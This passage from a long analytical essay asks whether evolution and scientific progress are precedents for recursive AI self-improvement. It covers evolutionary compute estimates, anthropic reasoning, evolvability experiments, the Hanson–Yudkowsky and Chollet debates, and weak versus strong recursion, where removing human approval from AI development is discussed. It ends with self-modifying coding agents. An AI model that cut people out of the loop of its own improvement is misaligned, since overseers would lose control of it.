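| Simulating the whole Earth, with a limit from thermodynamics | 10⁴⁵ |
| Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule | 10⁶⁰ |
| Allowing for the possibility that Earth was lucky | up to 10⁴⁷ |

Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* combines this minimum with the energy that the planet can radiate to set a thermodynamic limit on how much computation could have taken place on Earth.

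Cotra also worried that simulating early animals' DNA might take more computation than simulating their few neurons. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) puts the processing speed of all living things at more than 10²⁴ DNA letters a second. Her figure for neurons is 10²⁵ FLOP a second, so DNA would take more computation only if simulating each letter took more than about ten FLOP, which it might.

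Other considerations would make the total smaller. Natural populations are as large as their food supply allows, which is probably far larger than an efficient search needs, and an animal's survival is a very noisy test of its brain. Much of selection also acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defenses against parasites. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could reduce the total by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody knows which.

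Cotra left her central estimate at 10⁴¹. She put a weight of about 10% on the evolution anchor and another 10% on the possibility that training would take even more computation. She gave the remaining 80% to routes that need less computation.

### Fifty seconds of evolution

The largest training run known to the research organisation Epoch AI in mid-2026 was that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger ones may exist, since developers often keep such figures secret, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative noted in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Rerunning evolution would take 200 trillion times as much computation, on Cotra's estimate. Training runs for leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace they would close the gap in about 20 years, but a run would cost more than the size of the world economy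 long before then unless chips improved much faster than they do now.

If animal evolution performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, Grok 4's training amounted to about 50 seconds of it. Cotra made the same comparison for AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Its training took about 10²³ FLOP, less than a second of evolution. If AI training were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Training methods are clearly far more efficient than natural selection, at least for some abilities. But language models also learn from text written by people, so they get some of the results of evolution without repeating its computation.

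According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2025 review by John Crox found that Cotra's forecast from these anchors also underestimated the annual growth rate of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware.

### From blind evolution to directed search

People who cite evolution as a precedent often argue that if a blind process could produce intelligence, people who know what they are looking for should manage it far more cheaply. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to aircraft in 1976. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers put the argument in two premises:

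1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Few scientists would dispute the first. Shulman and Bostrom show that the second combines three claims. It assumes that producing intelligence wasn't extraordinarily hard for evolution, that it wouldn't be extremely difficult for engineers either, and that engineers will therefore do it soon.

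The comparison with engineers needs support from outside evolutionary history. Aircraft and cameras are evidence for it, but engineers have never built a machine that makes copies of itself from simple chemicals, which bacteria were doing more than three billion years ago. Anyone confident that engineers can solve problems too hard for evolution doesn't need the argument from evolution. The progress of AI since 2010 is better evidence of what engineers can do than the fossil record is.

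Another version of the argument proposes evolving AI on fast computers instead of relying on engineers' ingenuity. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that even a century of continued growth in chip performance wouldn't provide enough computing power to match evolution's. The method would then depend on more efficient search reducing the computation needed by perhaps 30 orders of magnitude.

### What one success can show

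Intelligence could be extraordinarily hard to evolve even though it evolved on the only planet known to have life. Whether it evolves on almost every planet with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it evolved. This is an observation selection effect, which means that the evidence comes only from places where someone exists to observe it.

How much this selection effect matters depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Every member of that group would find that intelligence had evolved on its planet, so finding this on Earth isn't evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily or rarely. Traits that intelligence doesn't require are still informative. If echolocation evolves on either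 1% or 100% of planets with observers, and the two were equally likely beforehand, then finding it on Earth makes 100% a hundred times as likely as 1%.

The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more such observers, so under this assumption our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence wasn't hard to evolve. But the same reasoning implies that anyone who gives even the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many people like them should be certain that it exists. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also look for evidence that doesn't depend on this assumption.

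Convergent evolution provides some evidence about intelligence that isn't biased by our own existence, because we could be here to observe it even if octopuses and crows had never become clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use separately from us. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food.

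But all these animals descend from the same worm, and what they inherited from it may have been the lucky part. Neurons, for example, evolved only once. In slides for a talk, Shulman offers three interpretations of the evidence. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from that worm, there may be a hard step between a crow's intelligence and a human's, or the worm may by luck have had a type of brain that was easy to extend.

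In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed another clue in the timing of evolution. Intelligent life took roughly four billion years to appear, and the Earth will probably be habitable for about 5.5 billion in total. Carter thought it would be a strange coincidence if the typical time for intelligence to evolve were so close to the lifetime of a habitable planet. If it were much shorter, intelligent life should have appeared much earlier. He concluded that the typical time is probably far longer, and that most planets like Earth never produce intelligence.

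The same reasoning limits how many lucky steps there can have been. Call a step hard if it would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps in a row by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ, so among the planets where all n happen in time, a share of 0.8ⁿ finish within the first 80% of the habitable period, as Earth did:

| Hard steps | Successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
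|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

Evolution therefore can't have relied on hundreds of lucky steps. But this doesn't show how unlikely each step was. Shulman and Bostrom quote the economist Robin Hanson's example of people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Even if one lock would take a million years on average, the few who succeed will have opened it in around 15 minutes, because otherwise they would have run out of time. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ fits the record as well as one with odds of one in ten.

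In the model, hard steps are also spaced fairly evenly over time, so more than one is unlikely to have occurred in the six million years since our line separated from the chimpanzees'. An earlier lucky step, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, may not matter to someone building AI on computers that already work. But it would matter if that step was the neuron and artificial neurons lack something important. The model can also miss dead ends. If nervous systems usually appear quickly but in a form that can't develop further, most planets would fail, and the timing on the planets that succeed wouldn't show this.

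The selection effect doesn't apply to all the evidence from evolution. Lenski's bacteria improved in the laboratory, and people would have been there to record the result either way. But the effect does hide how likely natural selection is to produce a human mind. If the true odds were one in a million planets, the expected computation needed to repeat the search would be a million times Cotra's 10⁴¹, which gives the table's upper figure of 10⁴⁷.

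### Whether anyone would evolve an AI

For decades, programmers have tried to evolve software by mutation and selection. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), Yampolskiy asked why nobody evolves substantial programs from scratch without human help, and concluded that it takes too much computation. The number of possible programs does grow quickly with length. If each instruction is one of 50, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ programs of 100 instructions, and each additional instruction multiplies the number by 50.

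The size of the search space can't be the whole explanation, because the number of possible genes is also vast, and evolution still found useful ones by modifying genes that already worked. This is difficult with ordinary computer code, since one wrong character often stops a program from running. A neural network is easier to improve gradually, because a tiny change to one parameter usually has a tiny effect. Training a neural network is also an automated search for software, and it now finds programs with billions of parameters that nobody could have written by hand. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore strong against random editing of ordinary code but has little bearing on other kinds of automated search, or on edits proposed by a language model.

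Steven Byrnes objects to the analogy itself in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. On the view he opposes, people write an outer program that searches automatically, as evolution did, and finds an inner program with general intelligence. The outer program does the design work, so the people who wrote it don't understand the result. The inner program can then think without the outer one's help, just as humans can answer a question without waiting for their descendants to evolve. Byrnes doubts that general AI will be developed in a way that has all these features.

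One of Byrnes's reasons is the history of engineering. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't breed generations of flying machines. Another is that automated search is best for programs that take little computing power to run and are extremely complicated, such as one that recognises a truck in a photograph. A learning algorithm takes weeks of supercomputer time to run, and its basic principles are simple enough for people to invent. Byrnes therefore prefers to compare the human genome with the code that engineers write to train a model, and a person's lifetime of learning with the training, so that the engineers take over evolution's role.

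The most obvious objection is that language models learn new tasks from a few examples in their instructions, using a method found by gradient descent, not by a programmer. Byrnes acknowledged this about GPT-3, a 2020 language model, but didn't think such learning would be enough for general intelligence by itself. Later models have gone much further this way than he seems to have expected, and their developers often can't explain how the models solve a particular problem. He is still right that people designed the networks and the training procedures.

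If he is right overall, developing general AI will take far fewer trials than evolution needed, and evolution is a poor guide to how people will do it. Neither conclusion rules out rapid self-improvement, because an AI system could also take over the engineers' role.

### Informed variation

A well-known way to reduce this waste is to propose better changes. If a fraction p of the proposed changes are improvements, finding one takes 1/p tests on average. Suppose one in 500 random changes is an improvement, but someone who understands the system can choose changes of which one in 20 is. Their choices would cut the average search from 500 tests to 20.

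Choosing which changes to test also makes the accepted ones more reliable. By Ioannidis's formula, with power 0.8 and α = 0.05, about 3% of the random changes that pass a test are improvements, compared with 46% of the chosen changes that pass. Natural selection couldn't benefit from such choices because its variation is, in Campbell's terms, blind.

Enzyme engineers have worked at both ends of this range. In 1993 the chemical engineers Keqin Chen and Frances Arnold wanted a version of subtilisin E, an enzyme that cuts up proteins, that would work in an industrial solvent. The enzyme is a chain of 275 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, so there are about 10³⁵⁸ possible versions. Chen and Arnold deliberately copied its gene inaccurately, put the copies into bacteria, picked the colonies whose enzyme worked best in the solvent, and repeated the process with those. The final enzyme had ten changes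 and was 256 times as active in the solvent as the original.

The variation was blind, but each round started from a working enzyme and changed it only a little, so this wasn't a search through 10³⁵⁸ possibilities. A 2004 study of an enzyme that repairs human DNA found that about a third of random amino-acid changes disable it. At that rate, an enzyme with two random changes has a 44% chance of still working, and one with ten has less than a 2% chance.

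Later engineers used measurements to choose the changes. In 2007 Richard Fox and colleagues improved an enzyme used to make an ingredient of a cholesterol drug. They measured many variants, each with several mutations, and fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each mutation contributed. This let them keep a good mutation even when it appeared in a poor variant, much as recombination does in sexual species. The resulting enzyme had at least 35 mutations, and the process became about 4,000 times as productive.

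Some proposals now come from neural networks trained on the sequences of natural proteins. In 2023 Brian Hie and colleagues used such models to suggest changes to seven antibodies, without giving the models any information about what the antibodies were supposed to bind. They tested no more than 20 variants of each antibody over two rounds. Binding improved by up to 7 times in antibodies that were already well developed and by up to 160 times in the others.

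A proposer's mistakes can all point in the same direction. In 2024 Frances Ding and Jacob Steinhardt found that protein models systematically give higher scores to sequences from species that are common in their training data. Engineers who want a heat-resistant enzyme may need sequences more like those of rare microbes from hot springs, and the models' scores can steer them away from these.

A shared bias does more harm than the average success rate suggests. If 100 proposals each have an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%. If all 100 instead rest on one assumption that has an even chance of being true, each has an independent 10% chance when the assumption is true and no chance when it is false. The average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 50%, and a thousand more proposals based on the same assumption would barely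 raise it.

Blind variation is slow but doesn't exclude any possibility in advance, so there is reason to keep some of it. If a developer uses a tenth of the tests on random changes, the informed search loses a tenth of its speed, but the combined search takes at most about ten times as long as a fully blind one, however wrong the informed proposals are.

### Deciding in advance not to evolve

AI researchers sometimes wrap an evolutionary search around ordinary training, as DeepMind did with its capture-the-flag agents. This outer loop typically costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as the training inside it. Kumaresan (2026), in *Knowing in Advance When an Evolutionary Outer Loop Will Not Help*, proposes a rule for deciding whether to build one. Researchers first try several cheap methods and measure how much each improves the result. They then calculate

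R = s/G

where s is the gain from the best one-off calculation based on the network's gradients and G is the largest gain from any of the cheap methods. If R is at least 90%, they don't build the outer loop. He pre-registered the rule, meaning that he committed to it before seeing the results.

In one project, he wanted to know which 1%, 2% or 5% of an add-on network's parameters should change when a language model learns a new task. Choosing them by gradient size scored better than changing all of them (0.324 against 0.302 for the 1% version), so R was about 1 and he abandoned the evolutionary search. The check took 50 to 70 hours on one graphics chip, while the search would have taken an estimated 400 or more. In an earlier experiment he did run an evolutionary loop, in which networks inherited their choice of parameters. It preserved 0.805 of the model's performance after damage, while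 choosing the parameters afresh at random preserved 0.906.

The evidence comes from one researcher's projects, with two or three runs per comparison. Evolution won in only one case with a low R, an artificial one in which the researchers had given the evolutionary search part of the answer.

The rule also has a more basic weakness, because G includes only low-compute methods. Suppose the best of these is the gradient calculation, which gains 10 points, and an evolutionary search would have gained 20. Then R is 100%, so under the rule the loop should not be built, although it would have doubled the gain. Kumaresan says a task with R below 90% where the outer loop still failed would refute the rule. But such a task would test the decision to build a loop, and the rule is mainly used to decide against one. To find out how often that decision is wrong, someone would have to build some of the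 loops the rule excludes.

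## Whether the process of improvement itself improved

Evolution and science both kept improving for a long time, but an intelligence explosion needs improvements that make later improvements come faster. To ask whether either precedent had this property, it helps to separate a system's capability from the effort that goes into improving it. Adding effort to the growth equation dA/dt = c·A^φ gives

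dA/dt = c·S·A^φ

where A is capability and S is the effort. In science, S is the amount of research, and in evolution it is the strength of selection. With S fixed, a positive φ means that past gains speed up later ones, and a negative φ means that each gain makes the next one harder. If the system does its own improving, so that S rises in proportion to A, the exponent becomes φ + 1. Growth is then explosive if φ is above 0 and exponential if φ is 0.

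### Evolvability

*Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) defines evolvability as "the genome's ability to produce adaptive variants when acted upon by the genetic system", that is, by mutation and recombination. A genome can be evolvable even if most of the variants it produces are bad, as long as a few are improvements. Evolvability is different from the variety in a population today. A species whose members are all alike can still have the capacity to vary usefully, just as salt is soluble even while it is dry.

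Evolvability depends on how changes in genes translate into changes in bodies. Wagner and Altenberg illustrate this with computer programs. In 1959 R. M. Friedberg reported that when he tried to evolve programs by mutating their code, each mutation more or less randomised what the program did. John Koza later evolved programs by swapping whole branches of their structure, and these programs did well on complex tasks. Selection could work on Koza's programs because some variants were better than their parents.

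In organisms, much of the benefit comes from modularity, where each gene mainly affects traits that work together. In 1995 biologists switched on a single gene, *eyeless*, in the wrong parts of fruit flies, and complete eyes grew on their wings, legs and antennae. Suppose a mutation improves one of an animal's ten traits and has an even chance of damaging each other trait it affects. The chance that it does no damage is 1 in 512 if it affects all ten traits, compared with 1 in 2 if it affects only two.

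Many biologists doubt that selection can favour evolvability, because selection rewards only what helps now. Draghi and Wagner (2008) answer that selection carries information about past environments, so the outcome depends on how well the past predicts the future, which researchers can measure. A gene that makes useful mutations more likely can also spread within a population by staying in the same genomes as the improvements it helped to produce, contrary to the objection that evolvability could spread only through competition between whole populations. Recombination soon separates the gene from those improvements, so Wagner and Altenberg think this works only in lineages that don't recombine.

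Bacteria provide the clearest cases. Six of Lenski's twelve *E. coli* populations evolved mutation rates about 100 times as high as their ancestor's because of faults in DNA repair, according to *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*. The higher rates brought only a modest benefit. In late measurements by Lenski and colleagues, the standard deviation in fitness between populations, including the high-mutation ones, was about 5%. Most of the high-mutation lineages later evolved lower rates.

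Sex is probably the largest improvement that evolution has made to its own process. In MacKay's example, it made adaptation more than ten times as fast. But sex arose more than a billion years ago, and evolution did not keep speeding up after that. Sex also made further gains in evolvability harder to select for.

### Selecting bacteria for the ability to change

As late as 2022, the evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner (2022) wrote that there was little experimental evidence that selection favours evolvability itself. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, have since provided some. They used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which has a type that makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of still liquid, and another that makes no cellulose. Each type creates conditions that favour the other. The researchers made lineages switch between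 the types repeatedly:

1. A single mat-forming cell founds a culture, which grows for six days. The researchers then look for a mutant that has stopped making cellulose.
2. One such mutant founds a new culture, which grows for three days. This time they look for a mutant that forms mats again.
3. A lineage that fails to produce the required type in time is declared extinct, and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage takes its place.

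The experiment had four groups of eight lineages each. In one group, every lineage failed at the 48th switch. In two others, the winning lineages had lost a DNA repair gene, which raised their genome-wide mutation rates by factors of 300 and 350.

In the fourth group, which went through 80 switches, the mutation rate rose at only one place in the genome. Mutations in a single regulatory gene came to account for 59% of the switches, and most of these added or removed copies of a seven-letter stretch of DNA. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so one extra copy puts the rest of the gene out of step and disables it. Losing that copy, or gaining two more to make 21 extra letters, puts it back in step. Cells often miscopy repeated sequences, and they do so more often when there are more repeats. With five extra copies, the gene mutated in this way more than 10,000 times as often as the ancestor's.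 Once lineages began to switch this way, extinctions fell from 26% per switch to 10%.

No step required foresight. The gene had already collected 24 mutations, each of which switched its carrier to the type that was useful at the time. Some mutations restored the gene's function by making cells transcribe it more, and DNA that is transcribed more often also mutates more often. The gene's tendency to mutate was a by-product of this increased transcription, and selection among lineages then kept it.

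More repeats cause more copying errors, and some of those errors add more repeats, so the gene's mutation rate could have kept rising. That didn't happen in the main experiment, where every lineage that gained copies eventually went back to one. The cultures were large enough to produce the needed mutant without an extreme mutation rate. When the researchers made the cultures 30 times smaller and allowed only a day for each switch, the surviving lineages ended up with eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

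The bacteria mainly became better at returning to two states that their ancestors had already reached. Switching early also gave them time to acquire other mutations, at least some of which were beneficial. Among switches from mat-forming to the other type, 21% of those caused by the repeats came with additional mutations, compared with 6% of the rest. Barnett and colleagues call their regime "contrived" and think selection this strict is probably rare in nature, but they expect something similar in microbes that have to keep evading an immune system.

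*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which researchers evolved a yellow fluorescent protein under strong selection and then selected for a new function, fluorescing in a different colour. The variants that had evolved under strong selection folded more reliably, so they tolerated mutations better and reached the new colour sooner.

### Evolution as a kind of learning

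The computer scientist Richard Watson argues that evolution can learn from experience much as a neural network does. In a 2016 paper with the biologist Eörs Szathmáry, he compared genes that regulate one another to connected neurons. In a simple learning rule for neural networks, the connection between two neurons strengthens when both are active together. Selection can likewise strengthen the regulatory connection between genes that are active together, without any teacher.

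Suppose the environment alternates between favouring long legs with large feet and favouring short legs with small feet. A mutation that always lengthens legs helps only half the time. A mutation that ties foot size to leg length helps in both environments, because any change that moves one trait the right way then moves the other too. With that link, a single mutation can switch the body from one form to the other, which previously took two. In simulations by Watson and his colleagues, gene networks that had evolved under several alternating targets could later regenerate those targets, even from partial starting patterns.

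In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found that such experience can also help with new combinations of familiar problems. They evolved simulated electronic circuits and switched the goal every 20 generations between two tasks with the same subproblems. The circuits evolved separate modules for the subproblems and could adapt quickly to each switch. Circuits evolved toward a fixed goal didn't become modular.

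Learning of this kind speeds up adaptation to the extent that the future resembles the past. It doesn't compound without limit, because a given set of environments offers only so much to learn. A population that has fully learned how leg length and foot size go together can't learn it again, and the link becomes a handicap if the environment starts to favour long legs with small feet.

### Whether brains became harder to improve

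Writers on AI are most interested in the human lineage. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks whether better brains were harder to improve, a question about φ. He thinks the record shows no steep fall in returns.

His simplest evidence is timing. He puts the interval from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* at roughly 3.2 million years, and the interval from *Homo erectus* to modern humans at roughly 1.8 million. If each advance had required ten times as much selection as the one before, the second interval should have been far longer. He answers the possible objection that the two advances weren't equal by saying that a graph of brain size over time is either straight or curves slightly upwards.

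Yudkowsky also infers from the brain's energy use and growth that better brain designs made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and further thinking brought little benefit, one would expect brains to shrink and the saved energy to go to other organs. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

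He also argues from population genetics. A mutation with a tenth of another's advantage has a tenth of its chance of fixation, so if both kinds arise equally often, the weaker kind contributes only a hundredth as much to fitness. If the advantage of new brain mutations had fallen steeply, brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

The timing argument has a weakness that Yudkowsky discusses. As hominids did more with their brains, they probably competed more by wits, so selection on brains became stronger. This would be a real feedback, but steady growth could then hide falling returns, because stronger selection would have made up for them. Yudkowsky thinks that only a "baroque" reading of the evidence would allow this. That seems too confident, since nobody has measured how strongly selection acted on hominid brains. The genetic argument doesn't settle the question either, because it is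 about fitness, and a small gain in intelligence can lead to many more offspring when rivals are nearly as clever.

The energy argument has a similar gap, because a larger brain would also become worthwhile if calories were easier to get. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham has argued that cooking did this by giving hominids more calories from the same food. Larger brains would then reflect better diets as well as better brain designs. Brain growth also seems to have stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do today, and Yudkowsky accepts that the returns on thinking or on brain size have probably levelled off in recent evolution.

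The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in 2018. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so the gap between chimpanzees and humans partly reflects a change in what selection rewarded. AI developers are already trying to make useful systems, so they shouldn't expect the same sudden jump.

Much of the human advantage may also have come from culture, and a species can start sharing knowledge only once. If that first step brought most of the benefit, an AI that shared knowledge perfectly would gain much less than humans did. Yudkowsky answers that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and that it would be odd if such a young species had already crossed every important threshold. The printing press supports his view, because it seems to have greatly accelerated progress long after people had learned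 to speak and write.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about the returns, they came from selection, and no hominid redesigned its own brain. His case for an explosion therefore adds a step in which an AI takes over the work that selection did. If returns are constant (φ = 0), that step turns steady improvement into exponential growth, and how dangerous the growth is depends on c.

### Extrapolating from earlier accelerations

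The economist Robin Hanson prefers to look at how often growth has accelerated before and by how much. In his account, growth was roughly exponential for long periods, and rare transitions made it suddenly faster. His figures are for brain size in the first row and for the human economy in the rest:

| Growth mode | Began about | Doubling time | Faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago | 34 million years | |
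| Humans | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | 140 times |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years | 280 times |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years | 60 times |

If growth sped up by another factor of 60 to 280, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months instead of every 15 years. In a 2008 blog post, Hanson estimated a doubling time of a week to a month.

If this is right, improvement has sped up several times, but each acceleration ended in steady growth at a new rate. Other economists see a continuous acceleration in the same history. In 1993 Michael Kremer argued that for most of the past million years, the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and the better technology that resulted fed more people. This is the nearest thing in history to a closed loop. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues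 fitted a curve of this kind to population data, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The loop broke soon after 1960, when people in richer countries chose to have fewer children. Estimates of ancient populations are also very rough, so it is hard to tell a smooth acceleration from a few jumps.

Hanson calls his method an "outside view", a term from psychology. People predict how long a task will take more accurately if they ask how long similar tasks took than if they imagine the steps. He distrusts detailed stories about how an AI might improve itself, because errors accumulate in detailed reasoning and because it is easy to invent new theoretical concepts. He wants to see such concepts work on familiar cases first.

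Yudkowsky replies with an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. For a time, economists had observed that higher inflation went with lower unemployment. When the US central bank tried to exploit this by allowing more inflation, firms and workers came to expect it, and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that an observed pattern may not hold once the behaviour that produced it changes, so economists should model that behaviour. Yudkowsky sees growth curves as patterns of this kind. Human brains produced them, and he sees no reason for them to stay the same once something else does the thinking.

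Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) kept the same slope even after the point where computers would be a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought that if engineers were producing the trend, faster engineers should make it steeper.

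He also objects that people who use the outside view choose different comparisons. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and one online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come true. These comparisons give different forecasts, and the outside view includes no method for choosing between them.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains their full exchange, including a disagreement about what to model. Hanson imagined software copies of human brains, which would let the economy add skilled workers as quickly as it could build computers. Yudkowsky thought this left out the most important possibilities, which were faster, larger and above all better-designed minds. He expected quality to matter more than quantity, because no number of chimpanzees can replace one human researcher. Hanson replied that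 every model leaves out important factors.

The Lucas critique is a good reason not to expect Hanson's doubling times to hold, and three or four transitions are very little to extrapolate from. But Yudkowsky can't get a forecast of his own from the critique alone. He also needs to know how quickly problems get harder, which he concedes is difficult to observe.

### Better tools and harder problems in science

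In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that science is already a system that improves itself, because scientists invent computers, statistical methods and instruments and use them to do more science. He reasoned that if self-improvement led to explosive progress, science should already show it. Science instead advances at a roughly linear pace, he thinks, although the resources devoted to it grow exponentially. He says in *The Singularity is not coming* that he sees the same pattern in every field he knows.

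His reasons were that the founders of a field make the easy discoveries, later researchers need longer training and specialise more narrowly, and collaboration gets harder as a field grows. Chollet adds in *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential* that speeding up one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* makes the same point by comparing AI progress to liquid leaving a bottle, which can flow no faster than the neck allows.

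Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale, however. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, notes that the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 100 points multiply a player's odds of winning by about 1.8. A straight line in ratings is therefore exponential growth in the odds. No scale for scientific discoveries is as well defined. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello replies to Chollet that civilisation has already gone exponential.

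Nicholas Bloom and three other economists avoided part of this problem in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by studying measurable quantities. They define research productivity as the growth rate that a given amount of research produces. They measure the amount of research by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives an effective number of researchers.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown 35% a year. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, so research productivity had fallen by nearly 7% a year. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also reports falling research productivity in farming and medicine. For the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since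 the 1930s while productivity growth slowed, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year.

Research productivity can fall by this measure even while each researcher achieves more in absolute terms. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and each researcher at the end of that period was adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year as one at the start. Bloom and his colleagues count every doubling as the same achievement, whatever the starting point, and on that scale better tools didn't keep up with harder problems.

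Their figures give a rough estimate of φ. If capability grows at a steady rate g while effort grows at a rate n, the equation requires φ = 1 − n/g. For chips, that is 1 − 6.7/35, or about 0.8. With a fixed number of researchers, progress would have fallen behind Moore's law but not stopped. If chips did all the research on chips, starting at today's pace, the exponent would be 1.8 and capability would become infinite after about three and a half years. In practice, the years needed to build factories would prevent this. Still, Yudkowsky's and Bloom's claims are compatible here, because the data that show ideas getting harder to find also imply an explosion if chips do the research.

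For the whole US economy, φ comes out at about −2. Even if better technology increased research effort in proportion, the exponent would be only −1, and improvement would keep slowing down. The calculation ignores that an economy could also spend its output on building more AI researchers, but the contrast with chips is large, and whether improvement speeds up depends on what is improving.

Forethought apply the same test to AI software. They find that the software probably improves faster than the number of researchers grows, which corresponds to a φ above 0. But computing power for experiments also grew rapidly over the same period. If much of the progress came from that, adding AI researchers without adding chips would produce less progress than the comparison suggests.

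Yudkowsky's main answer to Chollet is that science was never a closed loop, because people could use their discoveries to make better books and computers but not larger or faster brains. Essentially the same kind of brain did all the research in recorded history. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he argues that the difference between human and chimpanzee brains shows how much a better brain can matter.

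Chollet would say that books, computers and colleagues are part of how people think, so civilisation has been upgrading its intelligence all along. He has a point, since chip designers now depend on software to lay out billions of transistors. But scientists still use a human brain to choose the problem and judge the answer, and those steps haven't become a million times faster, as arithmetic has. The history of science is evidence about what happens when people improve every part of the process except the researcher, who could be the bottleneck by Chollet's own reasoning.

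### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI, distinguished weak from strong recursion in 2026. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make iron, railways carried the materials for more railways, and programmers write software with software. Ball considers this the historical norm and one of the most powerful forces in technology. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. He says this has never happened, as far as anyone knows. Even people don't do it. Each generation inherits more knowledge, but nobody designs their children's brains to be better than their own.

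Ball thinks the recent speed-up of AI research is weak recursion because people still seem to specify most of the tasks. He supports keeping people in control of AI development but doesn't think the risks of weak recursion justify banning the use of AI to improve AI.

The line between the two is less sharp than you might expect from their names. Suppose that people do part of the research and the technology does the rest, with a as the technology's share. If research effort is S = L^(1 − a)·A^a, where L is human labour, the exponent in the growth equation is φ + a. For chips, with φ at about 0.8, growth becomes explosive once a passes 0.2, well short of strong recursion. For the whole economy, with φ at about −2, even a = 1 doesn't make growth explosive.

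This formula assumes that extra machine work can always make up for scarce human work. If a person has to approve every design and can approve only one a week, progress can't go faster than that, however good the machines are. Full autonomy would then matter a great deal, because it would remove the last slow step. How much the distinction matters depends on whether machines can replace the human part of the work, and there is little historical evidence on that because people have always done it.

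Evolution and science each have only half of what strong recursion requires. Evolution runs unaided, and Barnett's bacteria became better at adapting without anyone designing the change, but it doesn't plan, while scientists plan but have never built a better scientist. This lack of precedent is only weak evidence that strong recursion is impossible, because until recently no technology could do research at all. But it also means that strong recursion can't be cited as something that has already worked.

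## AI systems that keep changes because they pass tests

Since 2025, researchers have built programs that edit their own code, test the result and keep versions that score well, without first proving that the changes are improvements. AI companies have also started using their models to help develop the next ones. Both provide more direct evidence about AI than bacteria or psychology journals do, but the runs have lasted weeks or months, and people have kept important parts of the process fixed.

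### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) presented the best-known of these programs in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They dropped the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires because, in practice, nobody can prove that a change to such a system will help. Even an apparently useful change, such as giving a coding agent a new testing tool, can help in one set-up and confuse the agent in another. They compared their approach to evolution, where mutations are "not verified in advance but are produced, trialed, and then selected".

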